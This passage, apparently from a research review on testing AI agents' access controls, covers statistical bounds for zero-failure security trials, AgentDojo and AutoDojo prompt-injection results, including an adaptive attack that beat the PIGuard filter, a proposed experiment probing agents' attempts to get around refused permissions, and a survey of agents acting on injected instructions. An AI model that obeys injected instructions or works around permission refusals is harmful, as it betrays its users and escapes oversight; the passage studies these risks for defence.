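Where chance does play a part, a zero still leaves room for failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is the value of p at which that chance drops to 2.5%:

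p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 18.5% |
| 56 | 6.4% |
| 168 | 2.2% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

An agent that leaks nothing in 500 attack trials could still have a failure rate of 0.7%, or seven leaks per thousand attacks. The trials are therefore weak evidence that containment will hold for an agent that strangers can message all day.

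This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a team runs 56 tasks three times each and sees no failures in 168 runs. If an agent that resists an attack once always resists it, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 6.4%, not 2.2%. The correct bound is probably somewhere between the two, but without any failures the team can't estimate how strongly runs of the same task resemble each other, so the cautious choice is to count tasks rather than runs.

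*DEPUTYBENCH* accounts for related results within a task by resampling its 71 tasks as whole groups when it calculates its intervals. This method fails for a perfect score because resampling all zeros produces only zeros. AgentDojo also has related results, on a larger scale. Its 629 original security cases combine 97 tasks with 27 attacks, so a weakness in one attack can affect dozens of cases.

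A statistical bound on a fixed attack's success rate does not apply to attacks that adapt, however many trials it is based on. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. The filter reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to zero. An adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the standard attack did with no filter. The filter also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

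### Comparing the three allocation rules

No published study appears to test all-or-nothing and partial grants on the same tasks. PRISM, ChainCaps and Atomix each report both completion and harm, but their tasks, models and faults differ, so nobody can use the results to rank the rules. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests task-limited access on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

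Shi and colleagues' paper comes closest to a direct comparison. When GPT-4o's initial rules stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When the rules could change as the agent learned more, with every expansion approved, attack success fell to 1.0% and task completion rose. This favours stepwise allocation over a single early decision, though part of the benefit comes from rules that became narrower during the task. Neither version refused a whole request because one part was unacceptable, so the comparison doesn't cover all-or-nothing allocation.

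A direct test would run every task under all three rules, and with full access as a baseline. It would need equal numbers of tasks with joint, separable and sequential needs, with results reported separately for each kind. Partial allocation helps with separable needs but not with joint ones, so an overall average would depend mostly on the mix of tasks.

Each task would run under several conditions:

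| Condition | What the researchers do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | Completion, waiting, approvals and unused access |
| Refusal | Refuse one permission the plan needs | Partial results, permissions left open, attempts to get around the refusal |
| Tool fault | Let an action succeed but lose the reply | Duplicates and use of more powerful tools |
| Injection | Put instructions in material the agent reads | Attack success, and completion under attack |
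| Inserted attack | Issue the forbidden call with the agent's own credential | Whether anything stops it |

Between the rules, the researchers should keep the model, prompts, tools, deadline and attacker's effort the same. They should also fix:

- *The ceiling.* If one rule can reach more systems than another, the test compares ceilings.
- *Expiry.* Stepwise grants often end sooner, and much of their benefit comes from that. All three rules should have the same arrangements for ending access, or the test should vary those separately.
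- *The approver.* A program can decide in advance which permissions it will refuse and how long each answer takes. People should take part in a second experiment, because they may judge a list of four permissions differently from four separate questions.
- *Faults.* Agents take different routes, so a fault should belong to an operation, such as the first attempt to publish, and not to a moment in time.
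- *The wording of tasks.* On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *AutoDojo*'s attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the request was fully specified.

Scoring has to allow for different plans, so Zhou and Zhang suggest writing down what each task permits and checking the recorded effects against that. They would distinguish forbidden actions that the system blocked, forbidden actions that it carried out, and permitted plans that it wrongly rejected. They would also change permissions during a run, for example by revoking one during a retry.

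The test needs more tasks than most of the tests described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in completion from 95% to 90%, researchers need about 430 independent tasks per rule. They need fewer if they run the same tasks under each rule and most results match. They should also decide beforehand what would count as good enough. Noyan required in advance that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that precision be at least 0.90. Precision falls as the model grants permissions a task doesn't need. No version of the model met both requirements. The version with the highest precision, 0.941, left 27% of tasks without at least one permission they needed.

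### Evidence from deployments

Laboratory tests can't show how companies grant access. The password manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 40% of the developers let agents keep access to systems and secrets after a task ended. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data nobody had approved for them. Of the developers, 47% had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions in a web page, document, email or tool result.

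Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident connected to non-human accounts with too many privileges. These can include ordinary automated accounts as well as agents. The survey doesn't compare incident rates between firms that grant persistent access and firms that don't, so it can't show that persistent access caused the incidents. 1Password is developing a product that issues credentials to agents and records who authorised them, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. The answers are self-reported, and developers may not know about every incident or may blame the wrong account.

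The survey is still useful evidence that long-lived access is common, because developers were describing their own habits. One respondent's story also shows why companies should track task completion alongside security. An agent at a mid-sized company kept using an expired credential, and nobody noticed until a major system went down. The team took a long time to find the cause because it had almost no logs for non-human accounts. The company had no way to see when an expired credential was stopping legitimate work.

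Companies could get better figures from their own logs than from a survey. For each grant, a log can record when the agent last used it and when it ended. Between those times, the agent had access that served no task. The log can also record how many requests the system refused and how many of those someone later approved, which gives a rough count of wrongful refusals.
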